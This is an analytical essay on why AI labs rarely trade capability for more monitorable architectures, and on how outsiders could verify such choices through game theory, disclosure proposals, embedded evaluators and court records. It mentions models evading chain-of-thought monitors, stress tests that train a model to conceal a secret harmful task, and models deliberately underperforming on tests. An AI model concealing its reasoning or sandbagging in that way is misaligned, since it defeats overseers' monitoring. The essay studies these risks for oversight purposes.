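Inoculation prompting has the best-documented use in a frontier model of any safety-motivated design that the leading labs have invented, and it required almost no sacrifice. The usual explanation for why such decisions are rare is that a lab that accepts a slower or weaker design loses business to a rival that does not. The strength of this competitive pressure depends on what a lab gains by being the only one to switch, and some obstacles would remain even without rivals.

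### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose between a readable design, whose reasoning people can check, and a faster one, whose reasoning they can't. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists lab A's first and lab B's second.

| | B stays readable | B switches to the faster design |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A switches to the faster design | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

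If B stays readable, A gets 5 by doing the same and 7 by switching. If B switches, A gets 2 by staying readable and 3 by switching. A does better by switching whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both switch and get 3, although both would have got 5 by staying readable. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to stay readable doesn't solve it, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

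Readable reasoning may also benefit the lab itself, since engineers use it to find faults and some customers may trust a product more if its maker can check how it works. If losing that benefit cuts the payoff for switching alone from 7 to 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, each lab does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs can keep readable reasoning without either wanting to switch, but they can also get stuck with a payoff of 3 each after both have switched, because neither wants to go back alone.

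Each lab's choice now depends on what it expects. If p is the probability, in A's view, that B will stay readable, A's average payoffs are:

- staying readable: 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p
- switching: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

A should stay if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, even complete confidence in B would not be enough.

The assurance game assumes that switching hurts a lab only if its rival stays readable. This is a reasonable assumption if the harm is losing customers, who can move to a readable rival but have no readable alternative once both labs have switched. Harder debugging would hurt a lab whether or not its rival switched. If it lowered both payoffs for switching in the original game by more than two points, staying readable would always be best, and neither lab would need reassurance about the other's choice.

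The history of readable reasoning fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted a policy against grading reasoning traces without any binding agreement, and neither has dropped it under pressure from a rival. OpenAI's researchers also act as if rivals' beliefs matter. After the reports about Astra, Pachocki and Micah Carroll tried to stop other labs from concluding that OpenAI had given up on monitoring. In a prisoner's dilemma this would be pointless, since rivals would abandon readable reasoning whatever they believed about OpenAI. This evidence is only suggestive, because reassuring rivals also protected OpenAI's reputation.

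Some evidence fits a prisoner's dilemma instead. Olson argues in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decided the commercial advantage of less readable reasoning was worth pursuing. But her comparison with an arms race, in which countries build weapons because they fear falling behind, also fits an assurance game in which cooperation has failed.

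A large enough saving could put the labs back in a prisoner's dilemma. In the fairest published comparison, looping saved less than a fifth of the training compute. If a more opaque design halved a lab's costs, the payoff for switching alone might rise from 4 to more than 5. The labs could then give up readable reasoning even if they valued it as much as before.

Real labs also differ in strength, which the two-lab game leaves out. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of an AI race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The model includes the gap between the two competitors, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, both sides would prefer to pause but fear that the other will exploit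 them, much as in the assurance game. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. If the same holds for design, a lab that is behind may be the most tempted by an efficient but opaque architecture, and reassurance among the leaders would not stop it.

### Obstacles that would remain without rivals

Even a lab with no competitors would need to know which design is easier to align, and researchers have often been unsure. The SoLU activation function did not make neurons as readable as Anthropic's researchers had hoped. OpenAI's researchers first recommended grading every step of a model's reasoning, and later recommended grading none. When the saving from a design is certain and the safety benefit of the alternative is disputed, a manager can easily justify taking the saving.

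For years, labs also lacked models capable enough to test such ideas on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, uncertainty is a weaker reason for not making such decisions now than it was in 2023.

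Uncertainty also does little to explain labs' decisions about latent reasoning, because their own industry body already advises against it. Where doubt remains, as with looping, a lab can fund experiments to reduce it.

The labs' investment in the transformer is another obstacle. They have spent years adapting their software and working methods to it, and graphics chips suit it well. A new architecture starts without these advantages, so it can do worse in early tests than it would after the same amount of work. Existing text also suits models that reason in words, because people have written down so many arguments and calculations, while no comparable collection exists for models that reason in internal numbers.

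Investment in the transformer has probably both helped and hindered oversight. It discourages labs from adopting unfamiliar safe designs, but also from replacing written reasoning with something opaque. Looping is easier to adopt because it keeps most of the transformer. MONA, Google DeepMind's short-sighted training method, needs no new architecture, so this investment cannot explain why no lab is known to train its products with it.

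Another obstacle is that a lab has to fix the main features of an architecture before it can train the model, while most safety tests need a trained model. Objections based on those tests therefore come late, when they are much more expensive to act on. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1 billion to train and a looped one costs $820 million, the largest saving in the comparison mentioned above. Switching to the ordinary model before training would cost an extra $180 million, while switching after the looped model is finished would cost another $1 billion and take several more months.

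The labs have said little about when their safety staff first have a say in architecture, so we can't easily tell how often this problem decides the outcome. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should have to assess alignment and monitoring risks each time they start to train a new frontier model, so he presumably doesn't expect every company to do this without a law. An assessment at that point would come before most of the spending, but perhaps after the engineers had settled on a design. Opaque serial depth could be useful earlier, because developers can calculate it from the plan alone.

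### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has a further reason not to give up much capability. It believes it can make the whole industry safer by building some of the best models itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to match its responsible practices because those practices attract staff. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

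Amodei acknowledges a conflict in this strategy, which "works better if you are the leading company", although "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Olson reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026 about AI that improves itself. It said that if the company paused, the "least cautious actors" would catch up and could "leave everyone less safe". She summarises the attitude as good guys believing they should build the technology first.

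In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to build more capable AI makes others race too, so it speeds up the race in exchange for its influence on safety. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify this. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker. Mowshowitz adds that someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter to candidates.

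The frontier argument limits how much capability a lab can give up for a safer design. A lab that is three months ahead could accept a design that set it back by one month, but not one that set it back by six. This rules out OpenAI's sparse networks, but not a readable architecture that costs 10% more. So the argument explains why labs reject designs with large penalties better than it explains why they have so rarely chosen designs with moderate ones.

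Secrecy may also help explain why such decisions are rare. Staff and customers can reward a responsible practice only if they know about it, and the leading labs do not publish their architectures. If Anthropic had turned down a more efficient design because it was harder to monitor, potential recruits would not have known, so the decision could not have attracted them. A lab that wants to influence others by example therefore has more reason to give up some of its lead for a practice it can announce.

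Anthropic says it has sacrificed time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Later that year it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

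Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the six-week delay to have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. He reports a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland was estimating the effect on AI capabilities, and Anthropic continued its other research during the delay. The decision could therefore have hurt Anthropic commercially while delaying dangerous AI very little.

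Neither sacrifice involved choosing a weaker design. A company may find a delay easier to accept because it ends, whereas a less efficient architecture makes every answer more expensive until the company replaces it. Investors may also object to a lasting disadvantage. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes the company's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

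### Attempts to change the incentives

A lab can promise in advance to accept a disadvantage, which makes it harder to change its mind when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, whatever other labs did. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

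The revision was about pausing, but it is relevant to architecture too. A lab that will not promise to pause unless it is well ahead is unlikely to promise to keep a slower design while it is behind. The new promise also gives rivals less reason to hold back than a promise to show restraint as long as they did. Because it depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, rivals could hold back and still be too close for it to apply.

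In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei didn't explain how the company would find this out. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic can still hold back without an unconditional pledge, but other labs cannot rely on Anthropic to do so again.

In September 2026, Amodei tried to change what all the labs could expect of one another by calling for coordination. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each lab, which Anthropic committed to on its own; common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries; and agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought labs should start setting standards voluntarily because legislation takes time.

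The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, but he was asking for help from a government that opposed the idea. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the desire for profit and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such rules would protect large companies, because newer ones could not afford to comply.

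In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. His other principles cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the general pace of development. They don't specify which architecture companies should use, but slower competition could make safer designs easier for companies to adopt. In the two-lab game, it would reduce the gain from switching alone.

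Coordination also creates a legal risk. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers such pacts. The government also withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that officials asked for public comments on new guidelines in 2026 but had not issued the guidelines when it was written.

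Amodei suggested that the government could issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

The labs had little time to find out how much they could safely agree on. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and that most of the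 coordination happened through the public statements of 12 September.

The plaintiffs say that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. The plaintiffs use the statement to argue that coordination began before September, but it is also evidence that people inside the labs felt the pressure described in the two-lab game.

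The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims against the company (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the labs made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

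If the plaintiffs win, the labs will find it harder to reassure one another. Each could still choose a readable design on its own and risk the payoff of 2, but a joint promise to avoid deep loops would be legally dangerous because it would keep a cheaper product off the market. A lab could give its rivals some reassurance, with less legal risk, by publishing its model's depth without asking them to do the same. That might still carry some risk, since the plaintiffs rely largely on the companies' public statements.

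### When the leading design is also easier to align

Labs could rarely give up capability to make alignment easier even if they all cared a great deal about alignment, because the trade-off arises only when the most capable design is not the easiest to align. If the same option were best on both counts in nine decisions out of ten, a conscientious lab would sacrifice capability in only one. In the other nine, outsiders would see it make the same choice as a company that cared only about profit.

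This reasonably explains the labs' choice of architecture until recently. Switching to a network that planned in internal numbers would probably have given a lab a less capable system that was also harder to oversee. Staying with the transformer was therefore sensible for safety, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

The account fits training methods less well, because choosing between them can mean trading safety for capability. A lab that uses ordinary reinforcement learning instead of MONA keeps more capability but gives up some protection against cheating.

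Making models more capable has also started to conflict with keeping their reasoning readable, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed. A lab that wants readable reasoning will probably have to give up some capability for it more often. If labs still rarely make that choice, it will be harder to argue that they had no need to.

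## Why outsiders can seldom confirm the reason for a design choice

If a lab rejected a more capable architecture because nobody could have monitored it, outsiders would have trouble confirming this even after the lab announced it. They would need separate evidence of what the lab built, what it rejected and why, and labs publish very little about the designs they reject or their reasons.

### What a lab built, what it rejected, and why

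People can inspect a finished model after the design decision. Its code, weights and training records would show how many layers it has, whether it loops them, and whether any grader could see its reasoning traces. People without access to these can still test how a released model behaves.

Rejected designs leave less evidence than adopted ones. A company that trained a large prototype will have logs and test scores, but engineers drop many ideas after a small experiment or a conversation. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that a company uses fewer resources if it stops work on an insufficiently monitorable architecture early in research. But stopping early also makes the reason harder to prove, because the lab would have little to show except a short experiment, which would look much like an idea that had failed for technical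 reasons.

The reason for a decision is even harder to establish, because it depends on what the lab would otherwise have done. Several people usually take part in a large decision. One may remember the safety objection and another the work of rewriting the training software, and both may be right. The best evidence would be a document from the time showing that the lab overruled its engineers for safety reasons.

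| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| What did the lab build? | Code, weights and training records | The released model's behaviour and a general description |
| What did it reject? | Prototypes, test results and research budgets | Almost nothing, unless the lab mentions it |
| Why? | Documents from the time, and separate accounts from people who took part | A company statement, often made afterwards |

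Secrecy about training shows how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A company that cared only about safety might keep such details secret, and so might a company that cared only about profit. In terms of probability:

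odds of a safety motive after seeing the secrecy = odds before × P(secrecy | safety motive) / P(secrecy | commercial motive)

If both probabilities are 95%, the fraction equals one and the odds do not change. An observer who thought the two motives equally likely would still think so.

To learn more, the observer needs a case where the two motives lead to different behaviour. A company worried only about malicious actors could show its architecture to a vetted evaluator. A company worried about competitors would hesitate if that evaluator also worked with them. Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR, which now has staff inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other firms. This suggests that commercial secrecy is at least part of the reason, although a leaked design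 could also reach malicious actors.

### What companies publish

Outsiders can learn much more from system cards about how models behave than about how companies designed them. OpenAI wrote in a 2025 system card that it had trained its o-series reasoning models "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". This phrase names a general method but doesn't specify what OpenAI rewarded. A reader could even take it to mean that OpenAI graded the chains of thought themselves, which is against its policy.

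Test results have the same limitation. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's fall in monitorability to greater capability, but says of the rest only that "we have various suspects". GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Outsiders can tell from these results that oversight has become harder, but not whether a different design would have prevented it.

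On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines what influences how well models reason without a written trace and how well they control what they write in one. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The study links architecture to reasoning without a trace, so it does not contradict OpenAI's September statement that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its trace.

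Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that efforts to save computing power also made reasoning less transparent. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading monitors. The study makes it more plausible that a company's choice of architecture affects oversight, but outsiders cannot learn from it why OpenAI chose its architecture.

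European regulators should receive more information than the public. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the version of the code published in July 2025, the filing, called a Model Report, includes a high-level description of the model's architecture and training method. It should also cover changes that affect safeguards, and the code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example.

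The public does not see the full Model Report. Signatories publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The AI Office can learn something from the full report about what a company built and how it differs from the company's earlier models. But a report on a finished model is unlikely to describe a rival design that the company turned down.

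For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta questionnaires that asked about architecture. All four said they did not use architectures that let models think in "neuralese" instead of English, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a METR staff member who ran the project. This is useful because it includes Google DeepMind, which has said little about how it treats reasoning traces. But the answers depend on how each company defines neuralese. A model that loops its layers a few times and still writes a long trace might or might not count.

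The METR staff member also says that each question on the questionnaire needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

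### Redwood's proposal for checking architectures

Redwood published its proposal on 10 September 2026, nine days after The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Redwood asks companies for three things, which it says they could provide without making their designs public.

The first is a regular report, verified by an outside evaluator, on how much hidden reasoning a company's architectures allow. Redwood suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth. The report would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes the company does not plan to release.

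Companies would publish the depth of their deepest near-frontier model in more than trivial use, and the depth of typical models that staff use widely. They could express each as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way. If a company reported that its typical models were 1.3 times as deep as a named open model and that one prototype was 40 times as deep, readers would learn that the company had made a very opaque design work fairly well, but not how many layers it had or how they fitted together.

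If no later product came near a depth of 40, the figure would also be rare evidence that the company had rejected an alternative. It would help show that the company had a real choice, the first of the four conditions, but not whether it shelved the prototype because of safety, cost or poor results in later tests.

As an alternative to depth, Redwood also suggests measuring what models can do without writing down their reasoning. An AI company would compare how much a new design raises a model's score without written reasoning to how much it raises the overall score. Suppose that in past models, a gain of 10 points overall usually came with a gain of 6 points without written reasoning. A new architecture that added 10 points overall and 15 without written reasoning would have moved an unusual amount of reasoning out of the written text. This test would also detect the effects of training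 changes that leave depth the same.

The second request is for regular evidence about monitorability itself, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Companies would report how well people can monitor their near-frontier models and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary.

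Redwood wants these experiments to include stress tests that, like SHADE-Arena, give a model a secret harmful task alongside its main one. Researchers would first tell the model to avoid being caught, then search for a more effective prompt, and then train it to conceal the harmful task. Training is important because a model might deliberately do badly in the easier tests. Researchers could also study misbehaviour from real use and look for the largest reasoning steps the model didn't write down.

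The third request is that each company publish a policy on trade-offs. The company would say which kinds of architecture could make monitoring much harder, what test results would persuade it that such a design was safe to use, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. It would also say roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to the more opaque designs.

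This policy would help most with judging motive, because it would record the company's reasons before it made a particular decision. Suppose a company promises not to use any design that lets more than 5% of hidden attacks past its monitor, and later gives up a cheaper design that lets through 12%. Outsiders would have much better reason to believe that the company rejected the design for safety than if it had explained itself only afterwards. But a company could still write a policy that forbids only what it already expected to reject.

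### What interviews could establish

Redwood thinks an evaluator could rely on interviews with employees instead of seeing the architecture, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. For example, a company might calculate a model's depth and tell the relevant engineers what figure it planned to publish. The evaluator would then ask several of them separately whether the figure was right and whether the company had left out any models. Anyone who knew the report was wrong could contact the evaluator confidentially.

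Such a check works better for facts that many people know. If each of n employees who know that a figure is false would report it with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 20 employees know the truth and each has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. With three employees, it is about 27%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently. In reality, fear of losing their jobs or shares could keep all of them quiet. But the comparison shows why a model's depth is easier to verify than the motive for choosing it. A whole engineering team knows roughly how a model works, while perhaps three or four people know why an executive approved it.

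The scheme would also leave out designs that the company never trained and prototypes too weak to count as near the frontier. If safety staff stopped an opaque architecture early, as Redwood recommends, it might never appear in the figures. Data on the share of research spending that goes to opaque designs could fill part of this gap. A steep fall in that share would suggest that a company had lost interest in them, but outsiders would still not know why.

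No leading lab is known to have adopted the proposal. OpenAI's November study comes closest to meeting the second request, because it compares how architecture and training affect monitorability. But it was OpenAI's own research, and there is no sign that OpenAI published it in response to Redwood. The Astra system card mentions a limit on further loss of monitoring but doesn't define it, so it meets the third request only weakly.

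Trade secrecy is an obstacle, but OpenAI has shown that a company can choose to share sensitive figures. In November it published how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as saying that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing the figures despite the real disadvantage to itself. The figures do not reveal Astra's architecture, but after publishing them OpenAI would find it harder to argue that commercial secrecy rules out publishing a single number for depth.

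### Evaluators inside the labs

The most promising route to verification opened in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could look beyond the finished model and ask engineers which options they had considered and dropped. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or refute. It warns that the assessments may achieve little without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. If a company said it had rejected a design on safety grounds, evaluators could investigate that claim in this way.

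Disagreement soon arose over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that findings could expose trade secrets, or that evaluators might carry information to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

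Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

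These rules matter especially for claims about design. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the details of an architecture that hides more of a model's reasoning matter to both competitors and safety researchers.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator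 METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the permitted redactions.

METR therefore has good access to Anthropic's safety practices but, by default, none to the design of its models. METR might still be able to do a check like Redwood's. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The company also says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is enough reason. Anthropic could approve the release of one depth figure and let METR ask engineers whether it was correct, without handing over the full design.

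Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three levels of access, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report. This review is unlikely to reveal why the company chose an architecture.

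OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, model checkpoints, training data and discussions with staff. In principle, source code could answer questions about architecture that Anthropic's arrangement leaves unanswered. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, and that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

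The assessments could still confirm part of the record on training. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether a monitor would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data and records of interventions during training. These might show whether another grader had seen the reasoning traces by mistake. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Neither assessment is meant to establish which architectures OpenAI rejected.

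Evidence about motives will be harder to publish because much of it comes from conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which say that Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

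Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team wanted more loops in Astra and that Pachocki refused because they would make its reasoning unreadable. OpenAI would have strong reason to confirm this. If the engineer instead says that extra loops had stopped helping, OpenAI would have less reason to confirm it, and Apollo would need other evidence. Published accounts of motives could therefore favour the company even if all of them were true. OpenAI cannot require redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limits the problem for written evidence but does not remove it for interviews.

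Access to staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages are among the most likely places to find a design debate recorded as it happened. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The confidential reporting channel in Redwood's proposal would be difficult to run under this rule.

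OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for turning what they learn informally into a company statement. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms did not meet Sam Altman's September commitment. That conclusion seems right, because an employee studying the same questions would not normally need permission to talk to colleagues.

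Outside evaluators may also receive incomplete records. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits. Reuters reports that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. They could tell because they knew roughly what a full record should contain, but an evaluator looking for records of a rejected architecture might not realize that anything was missing.

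The investigators praised the access they eventually received and stood by their findings. But they said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may be cautious even when nobody censors them.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September, is another source of outside scrutiny. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor tests them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the results.

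The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due.

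The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their work. Its main advantage here is that it covers Google. An auditor could ask whether Google DeepMind grades Gemini's reasoning traces, but the published terms don't require it. The audit concerns whether a company's controls work, so the result would not show whether the company chose an architecture because it was safer or because it was cheaper.

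OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also discussing a permanent standards body, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that such a body test the most powerful systems before release. Testing would show what those systems can do, but to learn about rejected designs, the body would also have to require companies to record major architectural decisions, preferably before training the final model.

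### Leaks, staff statements and court records

Without such records, much of what outsiders know comes from journalists' sources and from employees. A leak can be good evidence of what a company built. The story about Astra in The Information led Pachocki to give a figure for depth. But the story relied on a person whom readers cannot identify or question. Such a source may know the engineering well without knowing the executives' reasons for their decisions.

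Leaks are also a biased sample of decisions. Employees are more likely to contact a journalist about a design that worries them than about one their company dropped. If a lab had rejected ten opaque architectures and used one, outsiders might hear only about the one it used. The lack of leaks about rejected designs is therefore weak evidence that labs haven't rejected any.

Statements by named staff deserve more weight when somebody could later prove them false. Pachocki's claim about Astra's depth is fairly specific, and many colleagues must know whether it is true. A claim that safety mattered more than commercial concerns is much harder to disprove, because people can honestly disagree about which reason was more important. OpenAI's 2024 explanation for leaving traces ungraded also deserves some weight because of when it was given.

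Former employees can speak more freely but may know less about recent decisions. Steven Adler, for instance, was relying on press reports about Astra. Korbak is better placed because he helped investigate Astra's monitorability and had left OpenAI by the time its November study appeared. But even he could speak with more authority about the design's effects than about the reasons for it, which the people who approved it would know better.

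Lawsuits might produce better evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over documents from the time of a decision. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Internal arguments about giving up monitorability for performance could be relevant to that charge. The antitrust case over the labs' calls for a slowdown could also produce such documents if it reaches discovery. Either case could take years, and the companies could settle or persuade a judge to keep technical documents sealed.
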